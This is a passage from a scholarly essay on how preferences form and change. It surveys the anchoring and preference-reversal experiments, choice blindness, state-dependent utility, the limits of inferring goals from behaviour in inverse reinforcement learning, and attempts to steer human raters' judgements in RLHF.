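Agnes Callard thinks this gives too much importance to a single decision. In *Aspiration* (2018), she argues that people often acquire new values gradually and by their own effort. Love illustrates the gradual change. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes, smiling at a new acquaintance, having coffee or going to dinner doesn't transform anyone, but after decades together the couple's preferences and projects may have changed radically.

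Callard has to answer an old dilemma about self-creation. Either a person's new value follows from values she already has, and so isn't really new, or it doesn't, and so seems to be something that happened to her rather than something she did for a reason. Callard answers that people can act on what she calls "proleptic" reasons, which anticipate a value they grasp only in part. For example, a student takes a music class because she suspects there is something in symphonies worth loving, though she can't yet say what. She may need the promise of chocolate to keep listening, but if she came away with a good grade and no love of music, she would think she had failed.

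Callard's music student outwardly looks just like Stigler and Becker's listener, who builds up skill at producing an appreciation she always wanted. Much of what the student acquires is skill and knowledge, since she learns to hear themes and harmonies. But if her taste were fixed, she would have wanted musical appreciation as fully at the start as at the end, which doesn't fit her having to bribe herself. Callard adds that someone can acquire a final preference without being either argued into it or merely pushed. A teacher who helps the student is changing the student's goals at the student's own request.

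### Galbraith's demons and Hayek's novels

In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith attacked economists' assumption that production stays urgent in a rich country because people still have unsatisfied wants. He argued that production increasingly creates the wants it satisfies, which he called the "dependence effect". This happens passively when people see what their neighbours have bought and want it too, and actively when producers advertise. A hungry man, by contrast, doesn't need to be told that he needs food, Galbraith observed.

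Galbraith imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts or orange squash. If he had no part in bringing the demons, we should applaud anyone who found him these goods. But if he had bred the demons himself, and satisfying the desires they gave him made them work harder, we might wonder whether more goods were the solution.

Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961) that people learn nearly all their wants from others, apart from those for food, shelter and sex. Nobody would want literature if nobody had produced any, he argued, but that doesn't make literature worthless. If wants that are not innate were unimportant, so would be all of human culture. He added that no single producer determines what people want, because each competes with all the others and with everything else that influences consumers.

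Hayek and Galbraith agree that wants change but disagree about what follows. Hayek is right that a want's origin doesn't settle its importance. Galbraith is also wrong to infer that created wants are not urgent, because smoking creates an urgent craving for cigarettes.

But part of Galbraith's point still holds. Suppose someone has ten wants, eight of them satisfied, and a firm gives her an eleventh and then satisfies it. She now has nine satisfied wants instead of eight, and still has two unsatisfied ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on what we count, so the sale alone doesn't show she is better off. The same goes for a new reader of novels. If we think her life has improved, it's because we think novels are worth loving, and Hayek would need a similar argument for the orange squash.

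His point about competition is also only a partial answer. Rival sellers may cancel out one another's efforts to promote a brand, but they all encourage people to buy things. Few firms advertise public parks, and Galbraith's main worry was that private goods would crowd out public ones. Experiments are needed to find out how far advertising changes wants, and neither man had any.

### Judging the change from before and after

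If goals change, a person may have no standpoint common to before and after from which to judge the change. With *w* at 2, the commuter thinks her later self makes a mistake worth 14 minutes every morning by taking a 50-minute bus. With *w* at 8, she thinks the bus saves her the equivalent of 4 minutes. Measured in minutes, the loss is 3.5 times the gain. Measured in kilograms of carbon, the loss is 7 and the gain is 0.5, so the loss is 14 times the gain. To compare the two and judge whether the film harmed her, we must first decide whether a minute or a kilogram of carbon kept the same value for her, and her preferences don't determine which.

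Sometimes a preference shared by the earlier and later selves can settle which of them to trust. Cadilhac and colleagues discuss two cases from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. In one, a man is eager to book an expensive holiday, but if he waits until morning there is a 50 per cent chance that he will no longer think it worth the price. In the other, he is at a market where he thinks nothing is worth buying, but if he listens to the hawkers there is a 50 per cent chance that they will change his mind. The two decisions have the same formal structure, yet it seems wise to trust his later preference in the first case, by sleeping on the holiday, and his earlier one in the second, by ignoring the hawkers. Cadilhac and colleagues explain this by his preference not to be an impulsive person, which he has throughout.

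This solution works only if the further preference survives. The hawkers don't change a man's view of impulsiveness, but a religious conversion may, and the vampires no longer have the worries they had as humans. Asking people afterwards whether they are glad they changed doesn't help much either, because the former racist and the vampire are both glad, and a recruit to a cult may be just as glad.

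## The view that preferences are made at the moment of choice

The views so far differ on whether the film changed the commuter's *w*, but they all require that she had a *w* before she saw it. Many psychologists doubt this and think people often construct such preferences only when asked for them.

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic says he thinks the evidence mostly supports the view that people form preferences when asked to choose. He compares this view to that of a baseball umpire who says of pitches, "they ain't nothing till I call them". He limits the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. He argues that people have no "master list" of preferences to consult in these cases. They may start from a number and adjust it, go by the most important feature, or look for extra features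 that favour one option. Different ways of asking encourage different strategies, and so produce different answers.

This conflicts with procedure invariance, the basic assumption in economics that equivalent ways of asking should give the same ranking. Weight works this way, since a pan balance and a set of scales will give the same result for which of two stones is heavier.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

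Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic tested the assumption with gamblers at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. In one pair of bets, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. Each gambler chose one of the bets and later stated the lowest price she would accept for each.

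The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but they priced the long shot higher about 88 per cent of the time. Among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87 per cent priced the long shot higher. A gambler's choice was therefore almost no help in predicting which bet she would price higher.

Acting on such answers can cost money. Suppose a gambler prefers a safer bet to a long shot but prices the safer bet at 9 chips and the long shot at 15. If she is willing to trade at those prices, someone can sell her the long shot for 15, let her swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for 9. She ends up with neither bet and 6 fewer chips than she started with.

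The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit these results in 1979. They listed thirteen criticisms and possible flaws, including that people might behave oddly around psychologists. They strengthened the incentives, let participants say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals remained.

Random error can't explain this, because careless gamblers would overprice the safer bet about as often as the long shot. The gamblers weren't inferring anything from a cue either, since they could see all the odds and prizes. But they might have had real preferences and reported them with a bias. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested this by adding a sure sum between a person's two prices. Someone who prices the long shot above that sum, but takes the sum when offered a choice between them, has overpriced the long shot by the standard of her own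 choices. Such overpricing accounted for nearly two-thirds of the reversals, while only 10 per cent came from circular preferences. They proposed that people give more weight to a prize in dollars when they have to answer in dollars. Another experiment supported this explanation. The rate of reversals was 41 per cent for cash prizes, but 24 per cent when some of the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners.

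Slovic doesn't accept that choices reveal what people want and prices distort it, and another of his examples shows why. When respondents were asked to choose between two road safety programmes, 67 per cent picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other respondents saw the same programmes with one figure missing, and filled in a value that would make the two equally good. Only 4 per cent of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Both questions seem a fair way to find out how much someone would spend to save a life, and it's hard to say which answers were distorted. The simplest explanation is that most respondents had no settled figure for how much they would spend.

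### A price from a social security number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tried to change how much people valued products by using unrelated numbers. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students wrote down whether they would buy each one at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Then they stated the most they would pay, knowing that their answers might commit them to buying. The fifth of the class with the highest digits offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest digits offered $16. Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above a lower-rated one.

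Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have only a range of acceptable prices, say $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine. A price outside the range is easy to accept or refuse. If the price falls inside it, the student has little basis for deciding, and her decision becomes a precedent. Having agreed to pay $25 for the ordinary wine, she will price the better one above $25. Her answers are consistent, so an economist who saw only those answers might think they came from stable tastes.

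The students may have taken the number as a hint because they didn't know what a keyboard was worth. To rule this out, Ariely and colleagues had 132 people listen to an unpleasant 30-second noise, so that everyone knew exactly what they were pricing. They asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. The first group then demanded about 40 cents on average, and the second about 60. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, and the gap between them didn't close over nine rounds.

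In another experiment, 44 students got three such offers, one for each of three noises, in rising or falling order. The first offer still affected their prices at the end, and more strongly than the last one did. Someone who treated the offers as evidence should have reached the same final estimate in either order.

In a version with longer noises and higher payments, students with low social security numbers demanded $3.55 on average to listen, and those with high numbers demanded $5.76. But the numbers had no detectable effect on how annoying the students ranked the noise compared with nuisances such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. So the students seem to have known how bad the noise was, but not how to convert that into dollars.

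The same thing happened without money. Ariely and colleagues asked 59 people in Berkeley how long they would put up with noise to avoid drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. People first asked about one minute of noise would accept 82 seconds on average, while those first asked about three minutes would accept 162 seconds. The commuter's *w* is also an exchange rate between two unlike things, and she has probably had much less practice with it than the students had buying chocolate.

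Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec argue in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* that some people can't even tell whether an experience they have just sampled is good or bad. In one of their examples, students offered to pay for a poetry reading or expected to be paid for it, depending on which the first question had suggested.

### How well the anchors hold up

*On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) repeated the shopping experiment in a laboratory with computer-generated numbers and found almost no effect. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) tested both sources of numbers, in class and in a laboratory, and found an effect between the original result and this one. Neither the source nor the setting made a significant difference.

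Each figure in the table is the average price offered by the fifth of participants with the highest numbers, divided by the average price offered by the fifth with the lowest. A figure of 1 means the number had no effect.

| Product | Ariely and colleagues (55 people) | Fudenberg and colleagues (78) | Yoon and colleagues (116) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Art or design book | 2.34 | 0.81 | 1.81 |
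| Cordless keyboard | 3.46 | 0.92 | 1.32 |
| Chocolates | 2.16 | 0.87 | 1.26 |
| Cordless mouse or trackball | 3.03 | 0.77 | 1.50 |

Researchers also dispute the noise experiments. Maniadis, Tufano and List reported that they couldn't replicate one of them, but Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson argue in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (2013) that the new data were entirely consistent with the original.

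A meta-analysis of 53 valuation studies by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), *Anchoring in Economics*, found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early reports. A much larger one, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers 2,601 effect sizes from judgements of all kinds. The overall effect is large, but there is evidence that it shrinks or disappears when the number is random. (The two disagree about financial incentives, which made no clear difference in the valuation studies but went with weaker effects in the wider literature.)

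If informative numbers work better than random ones, some of the effect probably comes from people treating the number as a hint, and they may do so even when they shouldn't. Yoon and colleagues mention two earlier experiments in which 34 and 15 per cent of participants said their own social security number was informative. Still, in Yoon and colleagues' own first study, each extra dollar in a random number drawn from a deck of cards raised the average offer by about 19 cents. It seems unlikely that such a number would have that much effect only as a hint, so prices for ordinary goods do seem partly arbitrary, though less so than the 2003 results suggested.

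### Defending a choice one never made

An anchor works before the decision, whereas *Preference Change Through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) examines how a decision affects preferences afterwards. In the best-known experiment by Johansson, Hall and their colleagues, from 2005, participants were shown pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In some trials, he secretly handed them the other photograph instead.

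Participants missed most of the swaps and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, these explanations didn't differ significantly from the genuine ones in certainty, detail or emotion. Johansson and Hall named the effect "choice blindness".

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), their group showed participants the same pairs again. People who had missed a swap were more likely to choose the face they had first turned down. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* likewise found that attractiveness ratings shifted, at least in the short term, in favour of the face participants believed they had picked.

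In older studies of how choosing affects liking, noise in the ratings can look like a change of preference. Suppose someone rates two prints equally, takes one home, and later rates it higher. She may have liked it slightly more all along, but her first rating was too rough to show it. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* explains this problem and why it goes away if the choice doesn't depend on what the person likes. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes a study that meets this condition. Participants chose between dummy options while believing they were responding to something subliminal. They later rated the option they had "chosen" more highly, but only if they thought the choice was theirs and not a computer's.

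The most likely explanation is that people infer what they like from what they think they chose. That makes choice blindness a case of forming a belief from a cue, but the belief is about the person's own preference, and holding it helps make it true. A participant told "this is the one you picked" learns nothing about the face, which she can already see. Her first preference must also have been weak, since nobody would expect the trick to work on a strong preference, such as the one she has for her spouse.

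### Star ratings for television programmes

Online shops and streaming services often display a prediction of the rating a user will give. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) tested whether this prediction affects the rating the user then gives. In two of their three laboratory experiments, participants saw a predicted rating that the researchers had manipulated, watched a television programme, and rated it straight afterwards. Higher predictions led to higher ratings, and in the third experiment the effect grew in proportion to the size of the manipulation.

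The effect depended on how reliable participants thought the system was, which suggests that they treated its prediction as evidence. It's less clear what the prediction was evidence of, since they had just seen the programme. A viewer may know how much she enjoyed it but not whether that deserves three stars or four, and so use the system's number as a guide to the scale. If so, the prediction changed her rating but not her enjoyment. The experiments don't establish that she would choose to watch more of the programme, so they are weaker evidence for constructed preferences than the gambles are. The distortion still matters to the service, which uses these ratings to make further predictions. Adomavicius and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, looked for ways of displaying ratings that would reduce the distortion.

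### Plott's reply

Charles Plott, who had tried and failed to eliminate preference reversals in 1979, later proposed a way to reconcile them with economic theory. According to his discovered preference hypothesis (1996), people do have stable preferences, but need practice to find out what they are. Faced with a new task, they act impulsively and make mistakes. With repetition, feedback and real incentives, their choices become stable and reflect what they want. On this view, the casino gamblers reversed their preferences because they had little practice at pricing bets.

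Market experiments give him some support. Slovic reports that Chu and Chu (1990) and Cox and Grether (1994) eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Trading alone was not enough, since Knez and Smith (1986) had let participants trade bets and still found reversals.

A gambler who loses money whenever the prices she puts on bets disagree with her choices between them will change one or the other to make them agree, whether or not she has discovered what she prefers. A better test is whether people who start with different answers come to give the same ones, as they should if practice reveals preferences they already had.

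Ariely and colleagues ran a test like this with 53 students, who bid in groups of six to eight for the chance to earn money by listening to the noise. Everyone in a group had first considered the same arbitrary offer, either 10 cents or $1. Over nine rounds, bids within each group moved closer together, but the two sets of groups stayed apart, with average payments per noise of 8 cents in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the $1 groups.

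Plott could answer that nine rounds in 25 minutes is very little practice, and that nobody trades the product outside a laboratory. John List's 2003 study of sports memorabilia traders is closer to what he had in mind. Ordinary collectors tended to keep whichever item List gave them rather than trade it for another of similar value, as if owning it had made them prefer it. Experienced dealers showed little of this tendency. That fits Plott's hypothesis, although a dealer's choices may be stable because she knows what other people will pay for an item, rather than because she has discovered her own preferences.

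### Which preferences look settled

People in these experiments are most consistent when they rank similar things, such as a better wine over a worse one or a short noise over a long one. They are least consistent about rates of exchange between unlike things, particularly things they never buy. One study that Ariely and colleagues cite found that people would pay about as much to clean one polluted lake in Ontario as to clean all of them. In another, which Slovic describes, 41 per cent of participants chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer.

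Familiarity with a product does less to stabilise people's preferences than one might expect. In some of the studies, a random number changed the price people put on chocolate. Yoon and colleagues still found significant anchoring after asking some participants to recall what they had paid for similar products. The evidence on gambles is mixed. Lotteries produce the most famous preference reversals, but Fudenberg and colleagues couldn't anchor people's prices for them at all. Stable preferences seem to come from having made the same trade-off many times and lived with the results.

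Patients choosing a major operation have usually had no such practice. Slovic discusses an argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean about doctors who supply the facts and leave the decision to the patient. If the patient constructs her preferences while the doctor is informing her, describing the options and asking what she wants, then the doctor is helping to construct them, whether he means to or not. (Whether he does this fairly is a further question.)

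Even on this view, informing someone can differ from changing what she wants. Suppose the commuter has no exact *w*, but any value from 2 to 5 would fit what she already cares about. While she thinks the bus takes 50 minutes, she drives, because the bus beats the car only if *w* is above 6.7. If a friend tells her that it takes 33 minutes, the bus wins at any *w* above 1. Every value in her range favours the car before she hears this and the bus afterwards, so the friend has changed her choice by informing her, even though part of her preference was missing.

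Suppose the bus takes 40 minutes, and the friend says so. The bus is better only if *w* is above 3.3, which is inside her range. If the friend adds that the bus would save 3 kg of carbon, she may settle on a *w* of 5 and take the bus, since its total is then 45 and the car's is 50. If he points out instead that the bus would take ten minutes longer, she may settle on 2 and drive, since the car's total is then 38 and the bus's is 42. Both remarks are true, and she could have worked out either for herself. The friend can hardly tell her about the bus without also affecting how much she cares about carbon.

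The distinction between the two routes is therefore a matter of degree. It is clear when her range is narrow, or when the news is big enough that every weight in the range leads to the same choice. It is less clear when the range is wide and the options are close. A year of sometimes taking the bus and sometimes driving might narrow her range. Plott would say she had found out what carbon was worth to her, while Ariely and colleagues might suspect she had got used to the first number she happened to pick.

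## Can an observer tell which one changed?

The commuter took the bus both when a friend corrected her belief about its speed and when something raised *w*, the number of extra minutes she would travel to avoid emitting a kilogram of carbon. Giving her another option can help an observer tell which happened. Suppose there is also a train that takes 45 minutes and emits no carbon, so it counts as 45 minutes to her whatever *w* is.

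| What changes | Cost of car | Cost of bus | Cost of train | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 38 | 52 | 45 | Car |
| She learns that the bus takes 33 minutes | 38 | 35 | 45 | Bus |
| Her *w* rises from 2 to 8 | 62 | 58 | 45 | Train |
| She comes to believe that cars and buses emit four times as much | 62 | 58 | 45 | Train |

The train separates the second row from the third, but the third and fourth rows are identical. In the third she cares four times as much about each kilogram, and in the fourth she has only changed her mind about how many kilograms there are. If she thinks every published emissions figure is four times too low, adding more options won't separate them, because her choices depend only on *w* multiplied by the emissions she believes in. For the car, 8 × 4 is the same as 2 × 16.

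The observer might offer to cancel one kilogram of emissions in return for five minutes of her time. She should accept if her *w* is 8 and refuse if it is 2. But if her *w* is 2 and she distrusts all the official figures, she will count the advertised kilogram as four, value it at 8 minutes, and accept anyway. Asking her how much she thinks the car emits, or convincing her of the correct figure, works better. Once convinced, a misinformed commuter goes back to her car, while one whose *w* rose stays on the train.

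### Bets that mislead about beliefs

The same problem arises with probabilities, because expected utility multiplies each state's probability by the utility of the result there. If we multiply one state's probability by four and divide the utility of every result in that state by four, the products don't change. (The probabilities no longer add up to one, but dividing them all by their total corrects that without changing how she ranks her options.) So if the same result can be worth more in one state than in another, which economists call state-dependent utility, her choices determine only the product of probability and utility, not each factor.

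The commuter's *w* may itself be such a product. Perhaps she thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that carbon does serious damage, and would give up 8 minutes per kilogram if she were sure. Or perhaps she is sure, and would give up only 2 minutes. If a film raises her *w* to 8, it may have removed her doubts or made her care more.

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave conditions under which a person's choices among bets determine a single set of probabilities. The probabilities are unique only if we assume that a prize is worth the same to her whichever state occurs. Karni and Schmeidler dropped that assumption within Savage's framework in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, and the probabilities were no longer unique.

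Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, describes a political expert who believes a certain candidate will win an election. She thinks his victory would be such a disaster that she wouldn't care about any money she received after it. She therefore prefers bets that pay if he loses, and anyone who infers her beliefs from her bets will conclude that she expects him to lose.

Baccelli also discusses a case that the game theorist Robert Aumann sketched in a letter to Savage. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her, and an observer wants to infer from his bets how likely he thinks she is to survive. Suppose he thinks her chances are even, but a dollar would be worth only a quarter as much to him if she died. He is then indifferent between a bet that pays $10 if she lives and one that pays $40 if she dies. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same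 to Mr Smith either way will conclude that he puts her chance of survival at 80 per cent.

Sometimes an observer can tell from the bets alone that something is wrong. In one of Baccelli's versions, Mr Smith would become more cautious about money if his wife died, so that *x* dollars would be worth only √*x* to him. He again thinks that her chances are even. For a prize of $100, he would rather bet on an event that has a 10 per cent chance and can happen only if she lives than on her death (10 against 5 in expected utility). For a prize of $9, he would rather bet on her death (1.5 against 0.9). An observer who saw both choices would know that his bets did not simply reflect his beliefs. But if her death would instead make every dollar lose three-quarters of its value to him, his bets satisfy all of Savage's conditions, and an observer can't tell from them that the 80 per cent is wrong.

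### Adding questions or assumptions

One solution is to ask Mr Smith about hypothetical odds. Suppose he says that if the operation had exactly a 50 per cent chance of success, he would still be indifferent between $10 if she lives and $40 if she dies. A dollar would then be worth a quarter as much to him after her death, and the observer can correct the first estimate from 80 per cent to 50.

Schmeidler, Karni and Vind developed a method of this kind in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (1983). It uses the preferences a person would have under a hypothetical probability distribution, according to *Subjective Probabilities for State-Dependent Continuous Utility* (1987), which extends the method to prizes such as money. But *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that the 1983 method relies on an arbitrary auxiliary probability,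 so it doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

A later method, which *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalises, uses one set of preferences over ordinary bets and another over lotteries that settle both the state and the prize, such as a 30 per cent chance that Mrs Smith dies and he receives $40. The two sets of preferences must agree within each state. The method then recovers his probabilities, except for states in which he doesn't care what he gets, so money bets still wouldn't reveal what the political expert believes.

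Nobody can offer Mr Smith a lottery that decides whether his wife lives, so he can only say what he would prefer. Baccelli argues that any complete solution to the problem has to use preferences that go beyond choices. Answers to hypothetical questions can depend on the observer's wording, as they did for the gamblers and shoppers in the last section. But even a rough answer would help. If the observer learns that Mr Smith would hardly care about money after his wife's death, that is enough to doubt the 80 per cent figure.

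Another solution is to assume what one can't observe. Jakobsen (2024), in *Revealed Persuasion*, models a receiver who chooses an action after hearing from a sender who decides what to reveal. He assumes that an outcome is worth the same to the receiver in every state. An analyst can then identify the receiver's prior and utilities, and even the sender's utilities, from how the receiver ranks different sets of actions. This also works if the analyst sees only what the receiver chooses in each state, except when sender and receiver want the same things. In that case the sender tells the receiver everything useful, so her prior doesn't affect what she does and can't be recovered.

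Mensch (2025), in *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion*, assumes instead that the analyst already knows the receiver's prior and utilities, and tests whether a hidden sender could be informing her. Part of the test is to infer what she must have believed when she acted. Suppose the bus is fast (33 minutes) on half of all days and slow (50 minutes) on the others, and there is no train. The commuter takes the bus on 90 per cent of the fast days and 30 per cent of the slow ones, so 75 per cent of her bus trips fall on fast days. If she takes the bus whenever she receives one particular message, that message must have made her 75 per cent sure that the bus was fast. With *w* at 2, the bus then has an expected cost of 39.25 and the car costs 38, so she should have driven. The analyst can therefore rule out that someone merely informed her, but only because he knew her *w* beforehand.

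### Values and errors

These methods also assume that people are good at choosing what suits them. Someone who drives instead of taking the bus may care little about carbon, or may have misjudged which option suits her better. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, an AI technique for inferring someone's reward function from her behaviour. They consider the case where the observer doesn't know how rational she is.

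"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) divides an explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns any reward function into behaviour. All her biases and mistakes belong to the planner. Even an observer who knows what she would do in every possible situation can't tell which reward function is hers, because for each one there is some planner that would turn it into exactly what she does. An assistant that has to serve her without knowing which one is right can't rule out doing very badly. Whatever it does, under some reward function it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

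An obvious response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. They find that three absurd explanations of the commuter's behaviour are about as short as any explanation can be:

- She wants nothing, and her planner just produces her behaviour.
- In every situation she wants to do exactly what she does, and her planner picks whatever she wants most at that moment.
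- In every situation she wants to avoid exactly what she does, and her planner always picks the worst option.

Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and these three contain very little more than that. A sensible explanation must also specify where she goes wrong and by how much. For instance, if an irrelevant number affects what she offers for chocolate, the explanation must state how strong the effect is and why it is weaker for wine.

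We also can't use simplicity to tell a sensible explanation from its opposite. If we put a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner, the two signs cancel and the behaviour stays the same. The commuter now hates everything we thought she liked, but plans so badly that she ends up choosing it anyway. This explanation is hardly any longer than the original.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are close to the minimum length in any "reasonable" programming language, but they argue only informally that the sensible one is longer. Program length depends on the language, and one could devise a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. The opposite explanation is harder to dismiss, because adding two minus signs takes little space in almost any language. Counting running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem either.

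They apply the same reasoning to advertisements. Suppose a film leads the commuter to take the 45-minute train even though the car was better by her old goals. She may be rational, with goals that depend on whether she has seen the film. Or she may still want what she always wanted, and the film has made her act against it, in which case she loses 7 minutes' worth of value each morning. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, including what she would do if she had never seen the film, so even a perfect experiment on the film's effect wouldn't decide between them.

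Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the search is hopeless. People routinely judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions they didn't get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and suggest building a minimal set of them into AI systems. They describe an early attempt that starts by assuming a person is roughly rational, then adjusts for any systematic errors found.

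This reply seems right, but it helps more with the absurd cases than with the film. Everyone agrees that the commuter wants something and isn't trying to make her mornings as bad as possible. But people disagree about finer questions of rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Slovic and Tversky found that participants disagreed about which answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles was rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

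It may also help to look at how someone decides. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker with Bob and has an excellent hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and she calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and be relying on his confidence as a sign that he will. Both goals explain her call, although they are exact opposites here. If we could see her decision procedure, we would conclude that she wanted the money if it used her cards and called when she would probably win, and that she wanted Bob to win if it used his behaviour and called when she would probably lose. But we would need to know which part of the procedure represents the probability of winning, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain.

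### Yoghurt buyers and loan letters

Empirical researchers make stronger assumptions than these and then look for groups that the two routes should affect differently. The economist Daniel Ackerberg did this in a 2001 study of television advertisements for Yoplait 150, a new yoghurt. He reasoned that information about a yoghurt should mainly affect people who have never tried it, because people who have tried it already know what it tastes like. If the advertisements worked by giving the brand prestige, they should affect both groups. He found that they mainly affected people who had not yet bought the yoghurt, and concluded that they worked mostly by informing.

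His comparison is like the one the train makes possible for the commuter, and it has a similar weakness. People who have already bought the yoghurt differ from those who haven't in more than what they know. They may have settled into a habit that no advertisement of any kind would change much. And an advertisement can make a new brand seem glamorous to people who have never tried it, while those who have are harder to impress. The result counts against the idea that the brand's image kept attracting everyone who saw the advertisements, but it doesn't establish that what viewers came to believe was true.

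In letters offering loans in South Africa, Bertrand and colleagues instead varied content that gave no information about the loan. They added a photograph of a woman to some letters, and changed how many example loans the letters listed and whether they included a suggested use for the money. Listing fewer examples and leaving out the suggested use each raised demand about as much as the photograph did. A client who read the loan's terms carefully and cared only about them would have ignored all three.

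So information about the terms can't explain these effects, but the letters may not have changed what clients wanted either. A shorter list of examples is easier to read, and a photograph may just stop someone from throwing the letter away. Bertrand and colleagues concluded that the content appealed to intuition more than to reason. That conclusion is about how clients processed the letter and doesn't settle whether their goals changed. They also found it hard to predict which features would matter, so generalising from the ones that did would be risky.

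### Measuring the belief

Neither study recorded what people believed. Economists now often do, and *Designing Information Provision Experiments*, a 2023 review by Ingar Haaland, Christopher Roth and Johannes Wohlfart, describes the usual method. Researchers ask participants for their beliefs, give a random subset of them a fact, ask again, and compare what the groups choose or support. With the commuter, they would record that she expected the bus to take 50 minutes before she heard the news and 33 minutes afterwards.

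Experiments published in 2015 by Ilyana Kuziemko, Michael Norton and colleagues show why it is worth measuring both beliefs and policy views. Information about inequality in the United States greatly changed participants' views of inequality, but hardly changed which taxes and transfers most of them supported. Telling participants how few estates pay the estate tax, however, doubled support for it. Many were probably already willing to tax large inheritances but hadn't realised that the tax falls mainly on those.

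One way to check such an explanation is to look at people whose beliefs were already correct. If the fact works only by correcting a belief, it should hardly affect them. Suppose a second commuter has always known that the bus takes 33 minutes, but starts taking it more often after hearing this announced. The announcement must have affected her in some other way, such as by reminding her that the bus exists.

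Haaland and colleagues discuss several complications of this kind. Hearing any fact about a topic draws attention to it, so they recommend that researchers consider giving the comparison group a different fact on the same topic. Both groups then think about buses and differ only in what they believe about them. A fact can also change beliefs the researchers didn't ask about. Someone who hears that the bus is faster than she thought may conclude that the city has started to run it properly, and expect cleaner seats too. Participants may also repeat a figure or change an answer to please the researchers. Asking them again weeks later, in what looks like an unrelated survey, reduces that problem.

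The method is much better at showing that information did change a choice than at showing that it didn't. If the film raises the commuter's *w* and none of her measured beliefs change, perhaps a new property has started to matter to her, as Dietrich and List propose. Or the film may have changed a belief that the questionnaire left out, such as her belief about what her neighbours think of drivers. A longer questionnaire makes the second explanation less likely but can't rule it out, because it can't cover every belief.

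### Teaching people what to want

Researchers can also fix the goal themselves. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change the preferences people expressed without changing the reward function underlying them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. To learn a reward function from those judgements, its designers have to assume a rule for how people turn what they value into a preference between two pieces of behaviour.

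Participants compared pairs of short paths taken by a van in a simple computer game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first taught everyone the game's reward function, which sets the points for each kind of square and object, and excluded people who failed a comprehension test. They then tried to steer participants towards judging the paths by one of two rules. Under the first, the better path is the one with the higher score so far. Under the second, which they call regret, it is the one that loses less compared with the best possible play. A path on which the van collects a few coins while driving away from its destination can be better under the first rule but worse under the second.

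They tried displaying each path's figure under the rule, training people to use the rule, and rewording the question. The table gives the share of judgements that agreed with each rule. Each group had about 40 people when the figures were displayed, and 9 or 10 otherwise.

| What they did | Rule | Without influence | With influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Displayed the figures | Score so far | 48.6% | 75.3% |
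| Displayed the figures | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Trained people in the rule | Score so far | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Trained people in the rule | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Trained people, then changed the game | Score so far | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Trained people, then changed the game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reworded the question | Score so far | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Reworded the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

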